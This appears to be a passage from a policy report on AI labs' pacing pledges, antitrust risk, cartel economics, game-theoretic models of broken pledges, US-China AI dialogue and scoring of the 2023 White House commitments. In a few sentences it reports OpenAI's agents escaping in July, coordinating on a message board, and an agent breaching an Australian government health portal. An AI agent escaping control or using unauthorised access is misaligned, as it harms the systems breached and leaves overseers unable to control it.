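Aidan Gomez of Cohere made this charge the day after Amodei's essay appeared. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he accepts that the risks are real and that AI needs guardrails, but he objects to "a handful" of dominant companies writing the rules while also deciding how fast the technology advances. He calls this a cartel and offers two precedents. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission chose three firms whose bond ratings would count under its capital rules, and it never published criteria for others to qualify. Bond issuers paid for the ratings. Twenty-five years later there were still only three firms, and they went on to give top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages. In 1985 European car makers won an exemption from competition law by arguing that cars were too complex and safety-critical for just anyone to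 sell and service.

The rating agencies are the closer parallel because an approved list of AI evaluators could determine whether a competitor's model reached the market, whereas car makers controlled the dealers of their own brands. The agencies' record also suggests that a closed list can stifle competition without ensuring reliable assessments.

Gomez also has a commercial interest. Cohere courts "middle power" countries, and Fortune (2026) reported that its merger with Germany's Aleph Alpha would create a company worth around $20 billion. Cohere itself joined the White House commitments in 2023, when Gomez told Axios (2023) that he welcomed early government attention to regulation. He still wants solutions to come from the public and government, in consultation with industry, according to *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026).

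Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, makes this case from outside the industry. Speaking for himself on 15 September 2026, he said that companies seeking both new regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The combination matters because an exemption could let the established companies stop competing with each other while regulation kept out newcomers who might otherwise take their customers. Either measure alone would still leave customers with some competition.

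Other critics worry more about which developers would be harmed. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would stifle young companies, and that open models may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI. The newsletter AI Central similarly argues that if Congress turned the White House Accord's terms into law, the signatories would already comply, while smaller developers would have to pay to catch up.

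### How a costly rule can profit a large company

Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs, after a 1983 article of that name by Steven Salop and David Scheffman. A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its competitors more. Suppose a safety rule costs every developer $20 million a year for evaluators, security and audits, regardless of how many customers the developer has. Before paying that cost, a large firm and a small firm each make a yearly profit of $40 per customer.

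| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 10 million | 400,000 |
| Annual profit without the rule | $400 million | $16 million |
| Cost of the rule per customer | $2 | $50 |
| Annual profit with the rule | $380 million | Loss of $4 million |

The small firm closes. If all its customers move to the large firm, the large firm makes $396 million, still $4 million less than before the rule. It gains from the rule only if having one fewer rival lets it raise its price. An extra 40 cents a year per customer would be enough, if no customers left.

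A rule can therefore ruin small firms without benefiting large ones, and the damage to small firms doesn't prove that large ones wanted it. Lawmakers can prevent most of that damage by exempting small firms. California's SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the large firm in the example would pay and the small one almost certainly would not.

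Exemptions based on revenue help developers of open models less, because cost is only part of their difficulty. A developer that has published its weights cannot recall the copies, so it cannot promise to shut the model down if something goes wrong. A rule that required such a promise would end open release, however rich the developer was. That may be the right result for a model that could help somebody make a pathogen. But it would also remove a cheap competitor, and nobody could tell from the rule's wording which effect its supporters wanted.

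### When slowing down together becomes illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat some agreements as illegal per se, without examining their actual effects on the market. These include price-fixing and "naked" limits on output, whose only purpose is to restrict production. Courts judge other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

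The law firm warns that a court could see a joint slowdown as a limit on output. Companies would face much less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research while each set its own timetable. Even under the rule of reason, a safety motive might not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous structures, holding that nobody can defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is unreasonable. The argument for pacing comes close to that defense.

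This explains why Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Holland & Knight note that the coordination he suggested could extend to limits on training compute, the nature of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, saw no need for a waiver. He said OpenAI had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and cited the airline industry as a precedent, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

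Lehane and Amodei were partly talking about different things. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* likens sharing reports of incidents, vulnerabilities and malicious uses to the exchanges of cybersecurity information that American authorities approved in 2014. Lehane's claim is plausible for such reports, but Amodei's plan requires talks about release dates, spending on training or the pace of innovation, which come closer to what antitrust law forbids.

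Antitrust officials have mostly sided with Lehane. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, said on 17 September that any leading lab would get a meeting, but that none had asked for one. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

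Officials could instead write clearer guidance. The government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and in February 2026 the Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a replacement. But guidance covers only the agencies' own enforcement decisions. Private plaintiffs can still sue, as four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini did on 18 September. Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that a coordinated slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable. According to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*, the plaintiffs object only to the "shortcut" of slowing down by agreement, not to a company slowing down by itself.

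To win, the subscribers must prove there was an agreement. Their main evidence is the chief executives' replies to Amodei on 12 September and the employees' statement in July, neither of which limits anyone's output. Companies therefore have a legal reason to keep such pledges vague, because a pact with a date, a cap on computing power and a penalty for breaking it would be far easier to prosecute as well as to check.

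### Cooperation against copying

The companies have been more specific where their revenue was at stake. In April 2026 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI began sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum about rivals that copy their models. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says these rivals use distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of an expensive one. OpenAI has told the US government that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek do this. Businesses including Pinterest and Airbnb have experimented with Chinese models, citing lower costs.

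The commercial motive is enough to explain the arrangement, though there is also a safety argument for it, because a copy may gain a model's abilities without its safeguards. A copier that one company blocks can turn to another, so all three companies benefit from recognising it, and each would save very little by keeping its information to itself. Like the 2025 exchange of safety tests, the agreement could therefore survive without inspectors or much fear of disaster.

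It also does little about the danger that dominated the rest of the year, since detecting Chinese copiers more reliably would not have stopped OpenAI's own agents from escaping in July.

The arrangement could also face legal challenge. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the antitrust division, declined to comment directly on the arrangement but said his team monitored such matters.

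### How long self-interested agreements last

Cartels provide the best evidence on whether rivals keep agreements that profit them. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), a survey by Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow, found that cartels lasted about five years on average across the studies it reviewed. Few were close to that average, as many broke up within a year or so and others lasted more than ten.

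Cheating destroyed some cartels, but new competitors and the need to renegotiate when market conditions changed caused trouble more often. The cartels that lasted had usually built organisations that could monitor members, adjust the terms and keep newcomers out. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), a study of international cartels, Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels were less likely to fall apart if they had a plan for compensating members when demand shifted. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to fall apart. That finding weighs against any plan to enforce an AI slowdown by threatening to race again, though cartels already in trouble may retaliate more. The figures also leave out cartels that nobody discovered.

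AI is a hard market for such agreements because conditions change within months and outsiders are ready to enter. If the leading American companies slowed down together, Chinese and open-model developers could take their customers. Companies in a cartel would want to restrict those outsiders to protect profits, but companies in a sincere safety pact would also want to restrict them, since one developer without safeguards could defeat the pact's purpose. A company's wish to bind outsiders is therefore weak evidence of its motive.

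A selfish motive can make a useful pledge more reliable. In the two-lab game at L = 10, both labs would otherwise break their pledges. Suppose joint restraint lets them charge more, so that each earns 7 instead of 5 when both keep their pledges. If its rival keeps its pledge, a lab now gets 6.8 by keeping its own and 6.3 by breaking it, so a lab will keep its pledge if it is more than about 83% sure that its rival will too. When both do, the risk of disaster falls, and customers pay for the improvement through higher prices.

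That result requires the labs to profit from restraining the dangerous activity itself. If they profit from a certificate that only their rivals struggle to afford, they may support it for years while their own models remain just as dangerous. Companies can also use a joint standard to agree not to exceed it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, although all three had the technology to do better. Daimler avoided a fine because it revealed the scheme.

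### Telling safety from collusion

The companies answer that the rules they want would bind them first. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative, Amodei wrote that pacing works best through regulation of all American frontier companies, including those "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Altman has welcomed a federal framework. According to Infocom, OpenAI reportedly supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would require labs to submit new models to independent evaluators. Public rules like these would address part of Gomez's complaint, because elected officials would make the final decisions.

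Safety laws wouldn't settle whether the leading companies want safety or protection from competition, since companies can lobby for laws that hurt their rivals. In a 1965 case, a small coal company accused large mine operators and the miners' union of agreeing on wages that small mines could not afford. The Supreme Court held that such an agreement could violate antitrust law, but that joint lobbying of officials was legal even if the lobbyists meant to eliminate competition.

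Companies' conduct is better evidence than their motives, starting with who bears the burden of an agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic both made sacrifices when they paused, but those pauses don't show what either would do under a joint agreement. The leading companies would be making a similar sacrifice if they agreed to cap the training of their own largest models. An agreement would fit the critics' account if it required expensive certification for everyone while the leaders trained as before.

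Membership rules also help show whether a scheme is designed for safety. Such a scheme should publish its conditions, charge fees in proportion to size and admit any developer that qualifies. The SEC failed to arrange this for rating agencies. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points to Project Glasswing, a consortium whose members get exclusive access to a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model and use it to find security flaws in critical infrastructure. Restricting a tool that finds vulnerabilities has an obvious safety rationale, but it also gives members something their competitors cannot buy. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

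Prices and output are harder to interpret, because any real slowdown reduces output of some kind. A safety pact should delay the most dangerous capabilities while companies keep competing on price and ordinary uses. A cartel would more likely raise prices or let everyday products stagnate. OpenAI's price competition with Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 weakens the charge of collusion, but it also makes it harder to believe that the companies had agreed to slow down at all.

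## How differences in perceived danger weaken cooperation

An agreement between rivals can fail even if all are sincere and none hopes to profit from its failure. So far, both labs in the two-lab game have had the same L and believed the same odds, but real companies and governments disagree about both.

### Four ways to disagree

Partners can disagree about how likely a disaster is, how badly it would harm them, how soon it would come and whose conduct would cause it. Any of these disagreements can make a lab break a pledge it would otherwise keep.

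Suppose lab A accepts the game's chances of disaster and puts its own loss from a disaster at 40. If B keeps its pledge, breaking A's own pledge would add 6 to A's expected loss and gain it only 3 in the market, so A keeps its pledge as long as B does. Each row of the table describes a lab B that shares all of A's beliefs except one.

| Disagreement | What B believes | What B expects its own breach to cost it |
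|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Each chance of disaster is three eighths of A's figure | 2.25 |
| Severity | A disaster would cost B 15 | 2.25 |
| Nearness | The loss would come four rounds later, and each round of delay makes it count a fifth less | 2.5 |
| Source | B's breach would add only 5 points to the danger, because most of it comes from others | 2 |

In every row, B expects to lose less than the 3 it would gain, so it breaks its pledge, but the remedies differ. Better tests might settle a disagreement about likelihood, and a liability law can increase the loss a company expects. A disagreement about the source of the danger is harder to resolve, because more fear can make it worse. If B thinks the real danger is a reckless rival, and that winning the race itself would be safer, it believes that breaking its pledge lowers the danger, and it will do so however large a loss it expects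 from that danger.

### When one lab is more afraid than the other

Now suppose that the labs differ only in L. B's loss is 15, and A's is either 40 or 70. The payoffs are:

| | A, if L = 40 | A, if L = 70 | B, with L = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep | 4.2 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| This lab alone breaks | 1.2 | −3.9 | 5.45 |
| This lab alone keeps | −4.8 | −9.9 | −0.55 |
| Both break | −3.8 | −10.4 | 1.7 |

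A's greater fear does not change the outcome, because B does better by breaking its promise whatever A does. At L = 40, A would keep its promise if B did, but A can work out that B will not, so A breaks too and gets −3.8 instead of −4.8. The chance of disaster rises to 22%, leaving A worse off by 8 and B by 3 than if both had kept their promises.

At L = 70, A is frightened enough to keep its pledge even if B breaks its own, so B free-rides. B gets 5.45, more than it would if both kept their pledges, while A gets −9.9. The danger falls only from 22% to 17%. A company that publicises how frightened it is may therefore mainly convince its rivals that it will hold back even if they don't.

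When A's loss is 40, A could pay B to keep the pledge and leave both better off, provided that A could check what B was doing. Joint restraint is worth 8 more to A than a race, while B needs only 0.75 to make up for what it would gain by breaking alone. Governments did something similar under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, when richer members set up a fund to cover poorer members' costs. AI companies would find this harder, because paying a competitor to hold back a product is close to what antitrust law forbids. They could legally give away safety techniques, but that helps only if B would break the pledge because of the techniques' cost rather than the time it would lose.

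### Passing the burden, and two fears about partners

Historians of alliances call B's behaviour buck-passing, which means leaving a partner to deal with a common threat. In *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990), Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder asked why Europe's powers did this in the 1930s but followed their allies into war almost automatically in 1914. Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped that someone else would take on the burden of stopping Hitler.

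Christensen and Snyder argue that states treated their allies differently because leaders had changed their minds about how wars are won. Before 1914, leaders expected attackers to win quickly, so no state could risk letting an ally fall. In the 1930s, they expected defenders to hold out for a long time, so each state thought it could safely wait while others fought.

A company has a reason to wait for others to act if it expects dangerous AI to arrive slowly, or trusts a rival's safety researchers to solve the problem in time. It has less reason to wait if it expects one company's failure to ruin all of them at once. Two companies that fear the same disaster equally may therefore behave differently because one thinks others still have time to act.

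In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), Glenn Snyder argued that allies fear both abandonment, in which a partner deserts them, and entrapment, in which a partner draws them into a quarrel that is not their own. Reducing one fear tends to increase the other. A firm and detailed promise reassures a partner that fears desertion, but it ties the state that makes it to whatever that partner does next.

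Desertion is the more obvious fear among AI companies, because a company that resumes training while its rivals are paused gains a lead. Governments that depend on foreign models can fear it too. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to take its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline. SecurityWeek reported that the dispute fed European distrust of American dominance in AI. If the US government can suddenly withdraw a model from its allies, they have some reason to build their own, which adds competitors to the race.

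Entrapment is also a realistic worry. Shortly before the pacing letter of July 2026, technology companies published a letter defending open-weights models. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign it, and that Anthropic's statement three days later called for a crackdown on large-scale copying by distillation. A developer that wants to slow down but relies on open Chinese models might hesitate to join a safety pact led by Anthropic, for fear it would become a campaign against those models. Vague pledges reduce this fear, but they also allow partners to abandon the pact.

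### What groups do when they cannot see the edge

Laboratory experiments allow a more direct test of how perceived danger affects cooperation. In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008), Manfred Milinski and colleagues describe one designed to imitate climate change. They put students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group collected at least €120, everyone kept whatever they had left. If it collected less, each student lost all their remaining money with a probability that the researchers had announced in advance.

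| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | Expected money left if nobody pays | Money left if all pay an equal share | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

Groups that saw more danger cooperated more. Failing was reasonable for the groups facing a 10% risk, because meeting the target would have cost them more than they could expect to lose by missing it. The results at 90% risk are more worrying, because half of the groups still failed, though narrowly, even though every member knew the odds and stood to gain from success.

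In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how people behave when they do not know the threshold for disaster. They had 400 students play in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 chips, ten costing 10 cents each and ten costing €1 each. Each contributed chip paid 5 cents to every member of the group. If the group's total fell below the threshold, each member lost €15. Before contributing, the players proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but they could give less than they pledged.

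When the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, groups almost always avoided disaster or came close. An equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6, and a player who expected the others to give theirs could save €15 by doing the same, which makes this an assurance game. Groups did about as well when they knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20.

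Cooperation collapsed when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. Within that range, each additional €1 chip lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point. This was worth 15 cents to each player, and every chip also paid each player 5 cents. A player who contributed a chip therefore spent €1 to get 20 cents, although the ten players together got €2. Uncertainty about the threshold turned the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. The groups still set high targets, but players pledged less than the targets required and then contributed less than they had pledged.

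The same arithmetic shows when cooperation should return. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of w chips, one more chip is worth €15/w plus 5 cents to the player who gives it. That exceeds €1 only if w is below about 16. Barrett and Dannenberg's *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014) tested narrower ranges and found that behaviour changed abruptly. Groups often avoided disaster when the threshold lay between 145 and 155 chips, but free-riding returned when the range was wide. Research that halved the original range of 100 chips would therefore not have restored cooperation, because 50 is still far above 16.

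AI developers know much less about where disaster begins than Barrett and Dannenberg's players did. Nobody can say in what range of capability a model becomes uncontrollable, and Anthropic gave ambiguous test results as one reason for dropping its promise to pause. The experiment suggests that developers would set ambitious common goals, pledge less individually and do even less than they pledged, even if all of them were afraid.

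As with the experiments on promises, students playing for small sums are a poor match for companies. These students could not win a market by contributing less, and they had no public reputation to protect or regulator to answer to. The calculation about the extra chip is the same whatever the size of the stakes, but a company might respond differently, for example by paying for research to narrow the range.

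Everyone in a group also heard the same odds, so these experiments test the effects of shared danger or uncertainty, not of disagreement about the danger. *Combined Inequality in Wealth and Risk Leads to Disaster in the Climate Change Game* (2013), by Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Robert May and Stuart West, comes closer to testing disagreement. The researchers varied both money and risk within a group, and groups did worst when the poorer members faced the greater risk, because the members who could best afford to prevent the disaster then had the least to fear from it. But the differences in risk were real, and everyone knew about them.

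### One letter, several dangers

The employees who signed the pacing letter wanted the means to slow down but disagreed about almost everything else. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the comments that 70 of the first 1,134 signatories left on the letter's website. The commenters may not be typical, but their comments show how many different beliefs people can hold and still sign the same sentence.

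Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were most likely but took the risk of catastrophe seriously. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called the industry's course "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet, while Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that many experts considered an intelligence explosion plausible within two years. In its own statement on the letter, which thezvi quotes, OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

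They also disagreed about the source of the danger. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was contributing to a dangerous race. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought American labs could probably coordinate and saw a geopolitical arms race with China as the much larger threat. Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and avoid slowing while competitors advanced. Michael Thiessen of Google pointed to signs that China wanted to collaborate. Although Scholz and Moore both signed, a proposal for American labs to slow down first would please Scholz and alarm Moore.

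The senior researchers were cautious about the remedy. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take, and hoped they would not be "expansive or excessive". Danny Sawyer of Google thought that trying to pace automated research could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* concluded from such comments that signing did not mean agreement. The same was true of an earlier letter calling for a pause. In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) interviewed experts who had signed it, and Wired reported that many of them did not share the fear of doomsday that the letter had stirred up.

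John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, gave the best argument for signing anyway. He wrote that the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed, and he wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. It matters a great deal in the assurance game, because a lab that is willing to keep its pledge may break it only because it doubts its rival is willing too. But the signatories established common knowledge only that they wanted a way to slow or stop development. A lab deciding whether to stop would need to know at what point its rivals would do so.

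The number of signatures also varied by company. Anthropic's staff supplied 533 of the first 1,134, OpenAI's 330, Google's 191 and Meta's 62, although Google and Meta employ far more people than the other two. Most people at Google and Meta do not work on frontier models, so the counts are only a rough guide to opinion.

Mark Zuckerberg's doubts in September about an industry-wide slowdown were close to what one would expect from those numbers. He had delayed one of Meta's own models, so he evidently accepted that a particular model could be dangerous. But he doubted whether the race itself was dangerous, and a chief executive who sees danger only in faulty models has no reason to ask competitors to stop. He may also have been protecting a company that was trying to catch up, which would explain his remarks just as well.

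### Two accounts of one dialogue

The US administration appears to see losing its lead to China as a greater danger than moving too fast. Trump agreed in September 2026 to an alert system for AI incidents but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the two-lab game, this belief makes a lead worth more. If breaking the pledge brings in 6 instead of 3, a player will keep it only if L is above 40, rather than 20, even with a partner it trusts completely. It will keep the pledge alone only if L is above 120, rather than 60.

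The September agreement created a regular dialogue as well as the alert system. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The texts are otherwise nearly identical. Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, another round of talks in or by November, and a channel for reporting incidents.

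The name caused a small dispute. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". In Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), a Chinese spokesperson said only that China respected the American choice. The disagreement is harmless in itself, but it shows that each government will describe even a friendly, recent agreement in its own way. They would have more reason to describe a commitment differently if it required them to give something up.

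Their accounts differed on a more important matter after Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to US treasury secretary Scott Bessent, the two presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also gives Xinhua's version, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent described an agreement about military AI, whereas Xinhua described a general proposal by Xi. The two versions are compatible, but either government could later deny making the promise Bessent described.

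The presidents also disagreed in public about who should make rules. On the day of their meeting, Trump said in a speech to other leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). China wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. A central UN role would give more influence to countries that are behind in AI, so each government's preferred forum matches its position in the AI race.

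The two governments have more in common where neither is the source of the danger. Yeni Şafak reports that Bessent listed uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors among the subjects for future talks. A government that warns of a runaway agent would suffer some embarrassment but would not lose its lead.

Even this limited cooperation is unfinished. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to make companies at home report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that they would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. On 17 November, two days before the summit,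 public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Until the governments agree on a threshold, either can decline to report an incident without breaking a promise.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the modest results in September might be close to the most the US-China relationship would allow. He said the United States was ahead, but China was close enough to believe it could catch up. A limit on speed could take away the leader's advantage or the follower's chance to catch up, so a government in either position has reason to refuse one.

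### Who stayed away from Paris

The list of first signatories to the Paris Call of 9 November may not show who takes the danger seriously. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) names the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the companies Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

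The absence of Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments from Paris may mean that the most powerful actors fear a disaster less, or expect others to prevent it. This would be buck-passing as Christensen and Snyder describe it. But six weeks earlier Google and Meta had signed the White House Accord, which covers some of the same dangers, and Google was also helping to plan a standards body. Google may have preferred a different forum, or been reluctant to join a French initiative that its own government had not joined.

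Britain and Japan complicate the first reading further. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, took part in the meeting that launched the Call and offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. Neither country is on A Haber's list of signatories, although both have government institutes that study AI risks.

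An earlier declaration, from Paris in February 2025, shows that signatures are weak evidence of how much danger a government sees in AI. The United States gave no clear reason for refusing to sign. Britain refused partly because it wanted more attention to the danger. Its spokesperson said the text did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to NBC Los Angeles' *U.S. and Britain snub international AI accord in Paris*. China and 60 others did sign, according to tv3.lt's *Paryžiaus viršūnių susitikime dėl DI raginama kurti atvirą ir etišką dirbtinį intelektą*, but the text required little of them. It asked for AI to be open, inclusive and safe.

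Signing the 2026 Call is not strong evidence that a company fears the risk either. Black Forest Labs makes image generators and Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters, so keeping promises about evaluating models for loss of control will probably be less of a burden for them than it would be for Google. According to Libnanews, the French presidency's communiqué included no timetable or penalties. Anthropic and OpenAI accepted a potentially greater burden, but nobody yet knows how large it will be.

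The Call remains open to new signatories, so later events may help to explain why some have not signed. If Google joins once the common evaluation framework exists, it probably objected to signing an unfinished text. If it stays out but adopts the same tests under its own standards body, it probably preferred another forum. If it refuses to run comparable tests at all, it may fear the danger less than the signatories do, or it may simply want to save money.

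### How long an accident is remembered

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 brought some perceptions closer together. Walker Smith of Meta, commenting on the pacing letter, called the attack "a clear and undeniable warning sign". thezvi wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people became far more alarmed as details emerged about how long OpenAI's agents had shared a message board. An agent later breached an Australian government health portal. Triolo named unauthorised access by an autonomous agent as a likely reason for Washington and Beijing to alert each other, although before July the two governments might have struggled to agree on an example.

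Yet people interpret the same accident according to what they already believe. An engineer who already worried about loss of control sees early proof of that danger, while an official who worried about falling behind sees one company's poor security. Four months after the attack, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" in his speech at Shenzhen, though he added that "we have to watch it".

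Research on floods gives some idea of how such alarm spreads and fades. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014), the economist Justin Gallagher found that purchases of flood insurance in the United States jumped in the year after a flood, then declined steadily to their previous level, although the risk of flooding remained. Communities that were not flooded but shared a television market with those that were also bought more insurance, though the increase was about a third as large. This resembles the record of 2026, in which developers paused mainly after their own accidents, although companies may respond to risk differently from households.

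An agreement made after an accident can fail because the accident frightens onlookers less than victims. Suppose both labs start with L = 15, and an accident at A raises L to 45 for A and 25 for B. Each lab will now keep its pledge if it trusts the other enough, but A needs to be only 17% sure of B, while B needs to be 70% sure of A. Suppose they cooperate, and the added fear then fades at the same rate in both. When half of it has gone, B's loss has fallen to 20, the point below which B breaks its pledge whatever A does. A's loss is still 30, twice what it was before the accident, but A will also break its pledge once it expects B to.

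Joint restraint therefore lasts only as long as B, the lab that the accident frightened less, stays afraid. If the partners want it to last longer, they have to deter breaches in some other way, such as by admitting inspectors or accepting penalties, before B loses interest.

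## How far AI companies have kept earlier pledges

AI companies made most of their earlier pledges in 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT's sudden success alarmed governments, so by mid-2026 they had had two or three years to lose interest. Researchers have scored the White House commitments of 2023 phrase by phrase, and a watchdog has tracked the Seoul commitments of 2024. Evidence on most other promises is thinner and comes largely from journalists and the companies themselves.

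### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues split the eight White House commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a phrase from the text. They scored 16 companies 1 or 0 on each indicator. Fifteen of the companies had signed in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The scores used only what the companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports.

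One indicator covered the part of the commitment on unreleased model weights that calls for "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". To earn the point, a company had to say publicly that it restricts access to the weights to staff who need it. Restricting access to code or data did not count. Two researchers independently scored each company and recorded a quotation to support each score. They initially agreed on 75.6% of all 480 scores, and when they disagreed, all four researchers discussed the case until they agreed. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that earned the point on model weights. Anthropic did not, because its policy described tools for managing access without saying that they restricted access to the weights.

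The average was 52% according to the study's published abstract, and 53.3% according to its detailed results. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with four points. The averages for the eight commitments differ widely:

| Commitment | Average | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | Half the companies got full marks because they make no images or sound |
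| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do, and 5 published safety evaluations |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 2 showed that their trust and safety teams had real authority or resources |
| Sharing information | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum, and 2 shared non-public information with the government |
| Testing by simulated attack | 35% | 2 covered every risk that the commitment lists |
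| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | None earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewarding outsiders who report faults | 34% | 8 companies scored zero |
| Securing model weights | 23% | Only 1 company earned all three points |

The abstract gives 17% for securing model weights, but the detailed scores add up to 11 out of a possible 48 points, or 23%. The difference comes from Palantir, an American maker of data software for governments and businesses. The detailed scores give Palantir all three points, while the paper's introduction lists it among 11 companies with none. Without those three points, the total is 8, or 17%. With either total, companies showed less evidence for this commitment than for any other.

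The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed that September. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months explain the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months to publish something. They suggest that the promises better matched what the July group was already doing.

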